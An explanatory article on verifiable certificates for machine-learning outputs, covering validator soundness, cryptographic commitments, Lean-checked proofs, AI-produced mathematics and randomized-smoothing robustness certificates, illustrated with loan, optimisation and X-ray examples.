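# Verifiable certificates for machine-learning outputs

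## What a certificate is and what it can claim

A verifiable certificate is an output of a computer system together with evidence that lets someone else check a stated claim about that output. The checker does not have to trust the system, the company that runs it or the people who built it. A small program, the validator, reads the output and the evidence and either accepts or rejects. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary software such as sorting routines, graph algorithms and compilers. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data and nobody can tell from reading its code whether a given answer is right. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) calls this certifiable machine learning.

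Suppose a lender uses a learned model to decide on loans and has published a rule that monthly repayments must not exceed 35% of the borrower's monthly income. An applicant earns 3,000 a month and would repay 1,000 a month, which is 33.3%, and the model approves her. Along with the decision, the lender could provide evidence for a regulator, the applicant, or a bank that wants to buy the loan. People disagree about what that evidence should prove.

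### Certification schemes

*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, gives the most general definition. Given a set of possible inputs x and a set of possible outputs y, a specification ψ is the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x. A certification scheme for ψ consists of a set of witnesses w, which are the extra evidence, and a validator V, which takes x, y and w and returns true or false. The certificate is the triple (x, y, w). The program that produces y and w can be arbitrarily complicated and buggy.

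The scheme must have one property, soundness. For every x, y and w:

if V(x, y, w) is true, then (x, y) is in ψ.

If y is a wrong answer for x, the validator rejects every witness, whether a bug produced it or someone carefully constructed it to cheat.

Namjoshi and Zuck illustrate this with sorting. A program receives a list a of N numbers and returns a list b. The answer is right if b is in non-decreasing order and is a rearrangement of a. One pass through b checks the order, but checking the rearrangement from a and b alone is essentially as hard as sorting. So the program must also supply a list π that gives, for each position in b, the position in a that the number came from. If a is (7, 2, 5), then b is (2, 5, 7) and π is (2, 3, 1). The validator goes through π once, marking each position as used, and checks that each entry is a real position, that b(i) equals a(π(i)), and that no position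 appears twice.

The ticking is necessary. A faulty program might return b = (2, 2, 7) with π = (2, 2, 1). Here b is in order and each of its values matches the original, so only the repeated 2 in π reveals the error.

The check takes time proportional to N. Producing π also adds little work. Bubblesort, a textbook sorting method, needs one extra array and one extra swap each time it exchanges two numbers. The validator depends only on the definition of sorting, so it works for every sorting program that can supply π.

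A scheme is complete if every acceptable pair (x, y) has some witness that passes. A validator that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a scheme should be as complete as possible. Soundness matters more, however, because a gap in it lets the validator accept bad answers, while a gap in completeness only makes it reject some good ones. A rejection also carries less information than an acceptance, because the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the witness faulty.

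Even where a witness exists, finding it can be hopeless. Suppose the claim is that a certain program eventually stops. The number of steps it takes can serve as a witness, because anyone can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. No algorithm can find this number in every case, since that would solve Turing's halting problem, but a guessed number can be checked in the same way as a computed one. Much of the appeal for machine learning is that the search for a witness can be arbitrarily unreliable as long as the check is sound.

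### The trusted base and the cost of checking

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it should. It includes the validator and the mathematics that connects the witness to the claim.

For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. A witness is the pair of numbers −1 and 1, because 6 = −1 × 12 + 1 × 18. The validator checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the right-hand side, hence divides 6, and so cannot be larger than 6. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, insist that this reasoning be simple too, because a short validator does not help a user who cannot see why its approval proves the answer correct.

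They also give figures for how small a validator can be. In LEDA, a popular library of graph and geometry algorithms, the module that finds maximum matchings has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. (A matching is a set of edges in a graph, no two of which share an endpoint.) The planarity module has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. For years, when people asked who checks the checkers, Kurt Mehlhorn, one of LEDA's creators, answered that they were simple programs and so could be assumed correct.

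In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) put the checkers through formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what it should. This revealed an error in the matching checker. It never tested whether the pairs in the proposed matching were edges of the graph, so it could have accepted an answer with invented edges. A small trusted base is easier to get right, but it can still contain errors.

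A program that can tamper with its input can produce a valid certificate for the wrong question. McConnell and colleagues therefore want the checker to keep its own copy of the original input, or at least to watch for changes. In the loan case, if the lender's software supplies the income figure to the validator, that software is part of the trusted base.

Manuel Blum, who started the modern theory, required that checking take asymptotically less time than the program being checked. Namjoshi and Zuck find this unsatisfactory because it makes the standard depend on which program is used. They prefer to compare the computation needed to make and validate the certificate with the computation needed to check the answer directly against the specification. This comparison seems better suited to learned models, whose running time has little to do with how hard the question is.

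Making a program produce a certificate on each run can take much less human effort than proving that it is always correct. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a program transformation in the LLVM compiler system that is about 1,000 lines long. A full proof of its correctness took some 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert work. Making it produce certificates took 200 additional lines and three person-weeks. Unlike the full proof, the certificates do not guarantee that future runs will be correct.

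### Where the idea came from

McConnell and colleagues trace the practice of checking a result without redoing the computation to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which has a partial test for multiplication. The modern work began in 1988 with Blum, who designed what he and various co-authors called simple checkers. A simple checker is an efficient randomised program that judges whether another program's answer on a given input is correct, and is right with high probability. It may also run that program on other inputs. Blum and his colleagues mostly checked programs without modifying them. They noticed that extra output would make checking easier but did not pursue the idea far.

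Mehlhorn and his colleague Stefan Näher turned to extra output after an embarrassing error in LEDA's planarity test. The test, added in 1991, checks whether a graph can be drawn on paper with no two edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm had been proved correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it. Users had believed the answer partly because they knew the algorithm was correct.

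Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check. When the new test answers "planar", it returns an embedding, which lists the edges around each vertex in order. The checker traces the boundary cycles of the embedding and, for a connected graph, tests whether vertices plus cycles equals edges plus two. When the answer is "non-planar", the test returns a part of the graph that amounts to one of two small graphs that cannot be drawn without crossings. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), LEDA's developers adopted the principle for the whole library around 1995 and reimplemented all its algorithms.

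Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains one of those two patterns. Namjoshi and Zuck worry that a user who does not know the theorem may find the certificate unconvincing, and they conclude that what counts as trusted is partly subjective. I think McConnell and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because the user never needs the theorem.

The theorem guarantees that a witness always exists. To accept one, the user only needs to understand why a graph containing either pattern cannot be planar, which takes a few lines to prove.

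In computer security, George Necula and Peter Lee used certificates to let the core of an operating system safely run code from an untrusted source (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). In their scheme, which they named proof-carrying code, the operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. For the small network programs they tried, the operating system validated each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the code with no further checks.

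Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes two consequences. First, whoever runs the code sets the policy in advance and has to trust only that policy and the validator. Second, if someone alters the code or the proof, either validation fails or the altered code is also safe. The proof covers every run of a program, whereas a sorting certificate covers one answer.

### Logs, signatures, scores and explanations

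A log is easier to mistake for a certificate than anything else that accompanies a model's output. McConnell and colleagues consider using a program's full record of its own run as the witness, and they reject it. The record is easy to check, but a correct record establishes only that the program ran as written. Showing that the answer is correct also requires proving the program correct, which is the work certificates are meant to avoid. McConnell and colleagues do show that the program's text, a formal proof of its correctness and the record of the run together make a valid witness, but they admit that this is impractical. A credit model can't be proved correct this way, because nobody has an exact specification of "creditworthy" to prove it against. A log can still support the more modest claim that a run went a certain way, provided that nobody could have altered it.

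A digital signature ties a document to whoever holds a particular key. Necula objects to relying on signatures for safety because they rest on personal authority, and trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The lender's signature under "approved" makes the lender answerable for the approval, but it doesn't show that 1,000 is at most 35% of 3,000.

Confidence scores have a different defect. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) gives the example of a medical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation even though the drug label it retrieved contradicts one of the recommendation's claims. If the loan model attaches a score of 0.97, a statistician can compare thousands of such scores with later defaults to learn whether they are reliable on average, but the score gives a validator nothing to test for this applicant.

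An explanation ("approved because income comfortably covers the repayment") is more text from the same untrusted source. Koomullil points out that a model's written reasoning may rely on a step that the model never used. But the difference between an explanation and a witness is their form. SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, often support a "no" with a proof, which is also an explanation but is written in a fixed format that lets a checker go through each inference.

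### The cryptographic tools

In lending, unlike in the sorting example, the applicant's income is private, the lender regards its model as a trade secret, and either party may later want to alter the record. A few standard cryptographic tools deal with these problems.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that produce the same string.

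A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It must be binding, so that the lender cannot later open it to reveal different data, and hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the data before then. A hash alone is binding but may not be hiding. If the lender publishes the hash of "approve", anyone can hash "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matches. To prevent this, the lender hashes the decision together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the commitment. Incomes also need to be hashed with a random number, because a computer can hash every plausible salary in moments.

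A Merkle tree commits to many records at once. A lender can build one from its loan decisions by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. To show that one decision is among about a million in the tree, the lender reveals that record and twenty other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. Transparency logs, which are public and append-only, use Merkle trees.

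Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed a given message, byte for byte.

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The lender could prove that the income and repayment inside its commitments satisfy the 35% rule without disclosing either figure. The original form required the two parties to exchange messages, but Namjoshi and Zuck mention later versions, known as SNARKs and STARKs, that don't and so can serve as certificates. Soundness is slightly weaker here, because a false claim can pass, though only with negligible probability, and for many of these systems that bound holds only if the cheat has limited computing power.

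Hardware attestation relies on a chip instead of a proof. Some processors can load a program into a protected area, hash it, and sign the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user can then check which code the chip loaded. The trusted base now also includes the chip and its manufacturer.

### Four claims about one loan

None of these tools determines what to prove. Koomullil distinguishes semantic verification, which would show that an output is right about the world, from computational verification, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs. "This applicant can afford the loan" is a semantic claim, and no validator can check it. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify learned models for tasks whose specification is imprecise or incomplete, and lending is clearly such a task. A certificate for the loan therefore has to prove a narrower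 claim that is exact enough to check. There are four serious candidates for that claim, each based on a different view of what is worth proving.

A certificate can show that the answer obeys the rule. The validator computes 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 and 35 × 3,000 = 105,000, and accepts because the first is no larger than the second. The check uses only the decision, which is what affects the borrower, so the lender can retrain the model, replace it or keep it secret without changing the check. However, the certificate covers only what the rule covers. A cap on repayments restricts approvals but not refusals, so a model that refused every applicant would always pass.

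Others prefer to certify how the model behaves around this input, because a single acceptable answer may be luck. If the model approves at an income of 3,000 but would refuse at 3,010, something is wrong with it, even though its decision at 3,000 broke no rule. The claim might be that the model approves for every income from 2,900 to 3,100 with the rest of the application unchanged. At 2,900 the repayment is 34.5% of income, so the rule allows approval across the whole range. The witness is then a bound on the model's output over all those cases, including those no applicant submitted.

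A third view is that a certificate should prove which model made the decision. The lender commits to the model's parameters beforehand and then proves that this model, given this application, returned "approve". Cryptographers call this evidence a proof of inference. Much of what a credit model does cannot be written down as rules, so lenders usually test the model at length before deploying it. Those tests are of little use if the lender can secretly run a different model afterwards, or use a more lenient one for favored applicants.

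Finally, the lender can commit to a record of the input, model version and output when the model runs, so that an auditor can later replay the computation and compare the results. This method requires the least work from the lender at the time of the decision. It also lets auditors investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the model approved the loan, such as whether applicants from one district fared worse than the rest. But the record proves very little until somebody audits it, and an auditor can examine only the decisions the lender recorded.

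The four claims are largely independent. A clerk could type "approved" without running any model, and the certificate for the 35% rule would still be valid. If a committed model approved a loan at 40% of income, the proof of inference would be valid even though the decision broke the 35% rule.

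## Certifying the answer against a stated rule

People who favour certifying the answer do not mind that a clerk could type "approved" without running any model and still have a valid certificate, because the loan obeys the 35% rule no matter who approved it.

The case for checking only the answer is strongest for large models, because it is hard to prove facts about everything a huge network does. A validator that looks only at the answer does the same work whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion. Soundness also holds against an adversarial model, so the guarantee does not weaken as models improve.

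Barrett and colleagues subtitled their article on certifiable machine learning *Learn but verify*. In this division of labour, learning finds the answer and the witness, and ordinary verification determines whether they are accepted.

This division makes sense because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Giacobbe (2025) applies the idea to whole systems in *Neural certificates*. He trains a network on simulated runs of a system until the network represents a certificate that the system is correct, then validates the certificate with symbolic reasoning, which works on formulas instead of examples.

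Suppose a controller steers a warehouse robot towards a charging station. To certify that the robot always arrives, a network can learn a function that gives each position a non-negative whole number that falls by at least one with every move until the robot arrives. From a position numbered 40, the robot must arrive within 40 moves. A verifier only has to check single moves rather than whole journeys, which is why Zikelic (2025) describes a certificate as a "locally checkable witness of correctness". In his method, the controller and the certificate are both neural networks. A verifier searches for states in which the certificate fails and sends them back as counterexamples for further training.

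The claim about the robot covers all its future moves, so the verifier needs the controller's formula. The verifier doesn't need the model to check a claim about one answer.

### An optimisation example

A workshop earns 3 for each batch of one product and 2 for each batch of another. It wants to choose x batches of the first and y of the second to maximise 3x + 2y. Machine time, material and orders impose three limits:

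x + y ≤ 4

x + 3y ≤ 9

x ≤ 3

Neither x nor y can be negative, but fractions of a batch are fine. A network proposes x = 2, y = 2. The validator first checks that the plan is allowed:

2 + 2 = 4, which is at most 4

2 + 3 × 2 = 8, which is at most 9

2 is at most 3

x = 2 and y = 2 are both at least 0

The plan's value is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. So far the validator has needed no witness, but it doesn't yet know whether 10 is any good. For that the network, or any other program, supplies three multipliers, one for each limit: (2, 0, 1). The validator checks them as follows:

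2, 0 and 1 are all at least 0

for x: 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which is at least the 3 in 3x

for y: 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2, which is at least the 2 in 2y

the bound: 2 × 4 + 0 × 9 + 1 × 3 = 11

This works because every allowed plan satisfies the limits. Doubling the first limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the third, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. No allowed plan can therefore be worth more than 11. The validator can check this bound without using the second limit or searching through any plans.

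The check that no multiplier is negative is easy to forget. The multipliers (5, −1, −1) also give 3 for x and 2 for y, and their bound is 5 × 4 − 9 − 3 = 8. This would wrongly imply that no plan is worth more than 8, although the network's own plan is worth 10. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so adding up the limits no longer proves an upper bound.

Whether the network's answer passes depends on the specification. If the workshop asked for any allowed plan, (2, 2) passes. If it asked for a plan within 10% of the best, (2, 2) also passes, because 10 is more than 90% of 11. If it asked for the best plan, the validator must reject (2, 2), because 10 falls short of the bound. The best plan is x = 3, y = 1, which is worth 11, and the same three multipliers prove that no allowed plan is worth more.

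For linear problems like this one, the duality theorem guarantees that whenever a best value exists, some set of multipliers proves it exactly, so the scheme is complete as well as sound. It may no longer be complete if batches must be whole. For example, if the only limit is 2x ≤ 1 and x must be a whole number, the largest possible x is 0, but multipliers can't prove any bound below one half. A certificate for such a problem needs more, such as a division into cases with a bound for each.

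### Rules that an authority publishes

The workshop wrote its own limits, but in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of check for rules that a named authority publishes. They call their scheme proof-carrying output, after Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code.

The authority publishes a predicate φ, a test that takes signed inputs x and an AI output y and returns 1 or 0. The pair (x, y) is φ-compliant exactly when φ(x, y) = 1, whether or not the company has good procedures. The predicate must be decidable, meaning that some program always finishes and returns the correct value.

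The AI system returns its answer with a machine-checkable proof that the answer complies with the stated rule. Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checks some of these proofs step by step. Temporal logic expresses rules about events over time. For example, a rule might require a self-driving car's speed to fall below 30 km/h within two seconds whenever the car ahead is closer than 20 metres. Signal temporal logic can state this rule exactly for a recorded trip of fixed length.

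Whoever is legally responsible for the decision then has independent validators check the proof. That may be a person or, in the authors' scheme, an AI agent bound by smart contracts (programs that enforce an agreement automatically). Before acting on the output, the responsible party commits the following to an append-only ledger:

- the query and the specification
- the output and its proof
- the version of the validator
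- a trusted timestamp

The proof stays private until an audit. Someone who files a tax return this way can later open the commitment and show which figures, rules and proof supported the amount. Avni and colleagues list four properties of the ledger layer: binding, hiding, temporal ordering and audit correctness. Together these provide non-repudiation, so a filer who relied on one calculation can't later claim to have relied on another.

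If φ is decidable, an auditor could skip the proof and run the test on x and y. For the 35% rule, this would be quicker than reading any proof. A proof helps when the test is slow to run, or when the auditor would rather trust a small general-purpose proof checker than a separate program for every regulation. The ledger is useful either way, and Avni and colleagues describe it as their primary security contribution.

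They built working examples for tax computation, autonomous-vehicle compliance and recommendation transparency. The rules in these areas are exact enough to write in logic, but a model must still produce the proofs reliably. To achieve this, Avni and colleagues propose that regulators publish small language models, each trained on standard scenarios for one specification and the proofs for those scenarios.

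The scheme covers predicates in decidable first-order logic with bounded quantification ("for each of these 12 payslips", but not "for every possible payslip") and temporal rules over signals of limited length. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose and treat the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification as separate problems.

### Rules for systems that write prose

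Most of what language models produce is free-form prose. Koomullil accepts that no proof can cover the prose and instead certifies the calculations that surrounding software performs on it. He draws a trust boundary in the system, with the language model and every other probabilistic component below it. A layer above the boundary, written in Lean 4, another proof assistant, receives the model's outputs as structured data and issues certificates. Checking a certificate requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, its prompt or the random numbers it used.

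In the medical example from the previous section, the tool's recommendation had 95% support but contradicted a drug label by claiming that a patient whose kidneys clear 22 millilitres a minute was within the drug's permitted range. Koomullil's software splits a recommendation into separate claims and sorts them by whether the retrieved documents support them, contradict them, do both or do neither. It adds up the weights of the claims with contrary evidence and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. If 19 of 20 equally weighted claims have support and the label contradicts the other one, support is 95% and contradiction is 5%. A 2% threshold for contradiction would block the answer, while a score that counts only support would let it through.

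Lean can prove the computational claim that the contradicted share is at most 2%. Koomullil does not attempt to prove the semantic claim that the drug is safe for the patient.

A certificate must pass two tests. First, Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, must confirm that the proof establishes the stated claim. But Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a programmer leave a proof unfinished, and a program could get any claim past the kernel by writing "sorry" in place of every proof. The second test therefore lists every axiom the proof depends on, directly or through other results. The list must not contain "sorry", and it may contain only three standard Lean axioms and assumptions that the certificate openly declares.

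Koomullil sorts all the assumptions into four tiers. The lowest is the kernel's own logic, followed by mathematical facts that nobody has yet proved in Lean for this project, then cryptographic assumptions, and finally judgements by a machine-learning model or a person. Five assumptions in the last tier are permanent, including that a model correctly judged whether a passage supports or refutes a claim and that the software split the answer into claims correctly. Of the 46 statements he audited in the code, 17 depend on no axioms. The medical certificate is not one of these, since it holds only if a model read the label correctly.

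Koomullil tested the contradiction gate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions whose answers draw on several passages. The gate caught every contradiction he inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method, which measures how similar two texts are, had to block at least 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction.

The Lean proof explains little of that result. It guarantees the arithmetic after a model has judged what contradicts what, so the catch rate mainly measures that model's performance on contradictions the experimenter planted. Koomullil, the sole author, revised his hypotheses over several versions before the final run, in which all six passed. He documents the revisions, but six passes would be better evidence if he had fixed the hypotheses before any of the runs. The gate also can't catch an error that the retrieved documents share.

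His paraphrase experiments show that a valid proof can rest on a premise that is often false. A search system turns text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The certificate is useful only if changing a text's meaning moves the embedding further than rewording the text does. This held for only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but for 98–100% of long passages. The mathematics was the same for both. Because people mostly type short queries into search boxes, a developer would have to measure how often the premise holds on real queries before relying on the certificate.

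Koomullil also gives a formula for how much disturbance a chain of stages can tolerate when each feeds into the next. Stage i has a margin mᵢ, the change in its input that it can tolerate without changing its decision, and a gain gᵢ, the most it can magnify a change. The chain's tolerance is the smallest value, over all stages, of mᵢ divided by the product of the gains of the stages before it. Suppose the first stage has margin 0.10 and gain 3, and the second has margin 0.15. The second can tolerate an initial change of only 0.15 / 3 = 0.05, which is smaller than the first stage's margin, so the chain's tolerance is 0.05. Lean has checked the proof for two stages, but Koomullil has only specified the general version.

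A fourth experiment tested the approach on an agent, a model that takes actions such as deleting files. The model could only propose an action, and a small checked program decided whether the action met its preconditions. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, which was below his target of 95% but above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate deletions. The other unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them, and the log showed which conditions needed extending.

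### Training a model to prove its answers

Koomullil wraps certificates around a model that was not built to produce them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train the model itself to give an answer and then prove to a validator that the answer is correct.

The method starts from interactive proofs, in which the validator, called the verifier, asks the model, called the prover, a series of questions before deciding whether to accept its answer. A fixed witness is the special case in which the verifier asks no questions. People write the verifier by hand for one task and prove that it has two properties. Completeness means that some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer. Soundness means that, for every input, the verifier accepts any wrong answer from any prover, however powerful, with probability at most s, a small number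 called the soundness error. The verifier must also need less computation than the honest prover, since otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

These guarantees hold for every input, which is too much to expect of a trained model. Amit and colleagues therefore measure the model by its verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when the input comes from a stated distribution. If verifiability is at least β, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

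A student whose model scores 90% on algebra tests still doesn't know whether its answer to a particular question is right. A verifier lets her check. If it rejects the answer, she can ask again or use a better model. The verifier will often reject a badly trained model's answers, which wastes her time, but it will very rarely accept a wrong one.

Amit and colleagues offer two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate recorded conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model has its own conversations with the verifier and learns from those the verifier accepts. Their proof that transcript learning converges assumes a convex problem, in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Large neural networks do not satisfy this assumption.

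The experiment is much narrower than the theory. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two integers and prove the result. Such a proof needs evidence like the two multipliers that certified 6 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18. According to Paper Notes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a third-party summary, the best version reached 96% verifiability. The experiment shows that a network can learn to supply proofs. But computers have solved this problem efficiently for decades, so it remains open whether a network can also supply proofs for problems that people need a network to solve.

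In later work, Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as a large-scale use of their second method. This training has improved models, but it doesn't necessarily give users certificates. During training, the checker often compares the model's final answer with a stored correct one, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

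Other papers change the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Hammond and Adam-Day, trains the verifier as well as the prover, which could extend the idea to tasks where nobody can write a verifier by hand. But soundness then depends on how well the verifier learned. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier, who may make mistakes that the classical theory assumes don't happen.

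Lean is already a general-purpose verifier for formal mathematics, and the difficulty is getting a model to write proofs without errors. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) points out that one wrong number can invalidate a whole proof. If a model gets each number right 80% of the time and a proof needs 15 of them, the chance that all are right is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. Zhou and Li therefore use a small language model only to choose which operations to perform. An exact calculator does the arithmetic, and another program writes the Lean proof.

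Zhou and Li's system, SCOPE, has 135 million parameters and produced proofs that Lean accepted for 191 of 218 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model about fifty times larger, solved 18. The comparison is uneven, as Zhou and Li acknowledge, because the larger model had to write entire proofs without the calculator, and the problems came from three narrow families that SCOPE was designed for. But Lean checked both systems' proofs by the same standard, so anyone could count the successes without understanding either system.

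### Formal proofs in AI mathematics

OpenAI has since tried this on research mathematics. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the accompanying files, which list twelve main statements with the Lean code and axioms behind each. To find out what Lean had checked, a mathematician could read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not yet begun.

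On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs for many of them. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and the rest relied on ordinary written arguments. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error in an argument that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's account that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside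 experts.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable but worried about the ones without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. In the same article, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, said that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

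Where a Lean proof exists, the main remaining question is whether it proves the right statement. The twin prime conjecture, which remained open for centuries, is that there are infinitely many numbers p for which p and p + 2 are both prime. If someone typed "or" instead of "and", the statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might believe that the conjecture had been proved. Four days after the October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

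Two checks of other OpenAI proofs support the approach, though each needed experts. In the first, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem stands, but a reader who checked only the paper was not checking the argument in the Lean proof.

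The other was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. OpenAI announced it on 26 October and asked five outside physicists to assess it. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, and the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. They still accepted the result on 10 November, after confirming that the proof's roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof settles only the first half of the official problem and that the written version had not been published.

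This is about as far as one can go in checking an answer without examining the model. Five experts accepted an answer, with good reason, without knowing how the system found it or fully following its written argument. They still had to know the subject well enough to recognise that the Lean statement expressed the right question. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a proof is worthwhile. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a proof that passes Lean may be unoriginal or answer a question that nobody cares about.

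### Tasks without a written specification

Mathematics, production planning, timetabling and much of tax law suit this approach because people can state the problem exactly before anyone solves it. In other fields, answer-checking can still certify part of a task. For example, no rule defines a correct radiology report, but a hospital can require that no report describes an organ that the patient's records show was removed. Such checks catch real errors but leave gaps, just as Koomullil's conditions let some unsafe actions through.

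Writing a more complete rule won't always help, because for some tasks it would make the network redundant. Suppose a network looks at an X-ray and answers "tumour" or "no tumour". If a program could tell from the image alone whether each answer was right, the hospital could check both answers with it, use the one that passed, and do without the network. Certifying the answer is most useful when there are far too many possible answers to try and a right one is easy to recognise, as with a proof or a timetable. The X-ray has only two possible answers, and the only hard part is recognising the right one.

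## Certifying how the model behaves around an input

A hospital has no program that can check whether "tumour" is the right answer for an X-ray, because it would use such a program in place of the model. But it can state exactly a weaker requirement, that the answer should not depend on changes to the image that are too small for a radiologist to see. Many trained networks fail this requirement. By choosing which pixels to brighten or darken, someone can often change a network's answer without visibly changing the image, and researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

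*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier f as ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. For images, the distance is usually the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. A certificate at x supplies a radius ε and evidence that f is ε-robust there.

Testing can't establish how a model behaves under every change to an input within a given radius. If just 20 brightness values may each go up, go down or stay the same, there are about 3.5 billion images to try, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Many proposed defences have also resisted every known attack until someone designed a better one. A proof covers all changes within the radius, including those nobody has thought of trying.

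The requirement doesn't involve tumours, so the same methods apply to tasks for which nobody can define a right answer. But the claim now concerns the model, so the validator needs the network or evidence from someone who has it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier from the network's outputs on noisy copies of the input, and certifies that classifier instead of the original network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that those outputs alone can support.

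The method starts by making many copies of the image and adding random Gaussian noise to every number in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, stays the same for all images. The network classifies each copy, and the most common class wins the vote. Let pA be the probability that the network gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is then the same for every image closer than

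R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a fraction p of the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the calculation is:

Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28

Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 0.64, or a hundred values to change by 0.064 each.

The proof uses the worst case among all networks that could have produced these votes. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the "tumour" vote falls fastest if the network's boundary between "tumour" and "no tumour" is a flat surface perpendicular to the move. With 90% of the cloud on the "tumour" side, that surface is 1.28 standard deviations (σ) from the cloud's centre. Since σ is 0.5, a move of 0.64 brings the centre to the surface and the vote to 50–50. Any shorter move leaves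 "tumour" ahead, regardless of the network's internal structure.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigns 90,400 of the 100,000 to that class, the bound is just over 0.90. They used 1 minus this bound as the upper bound on pB. If the bound on pA is no more than one half, the method abstains.

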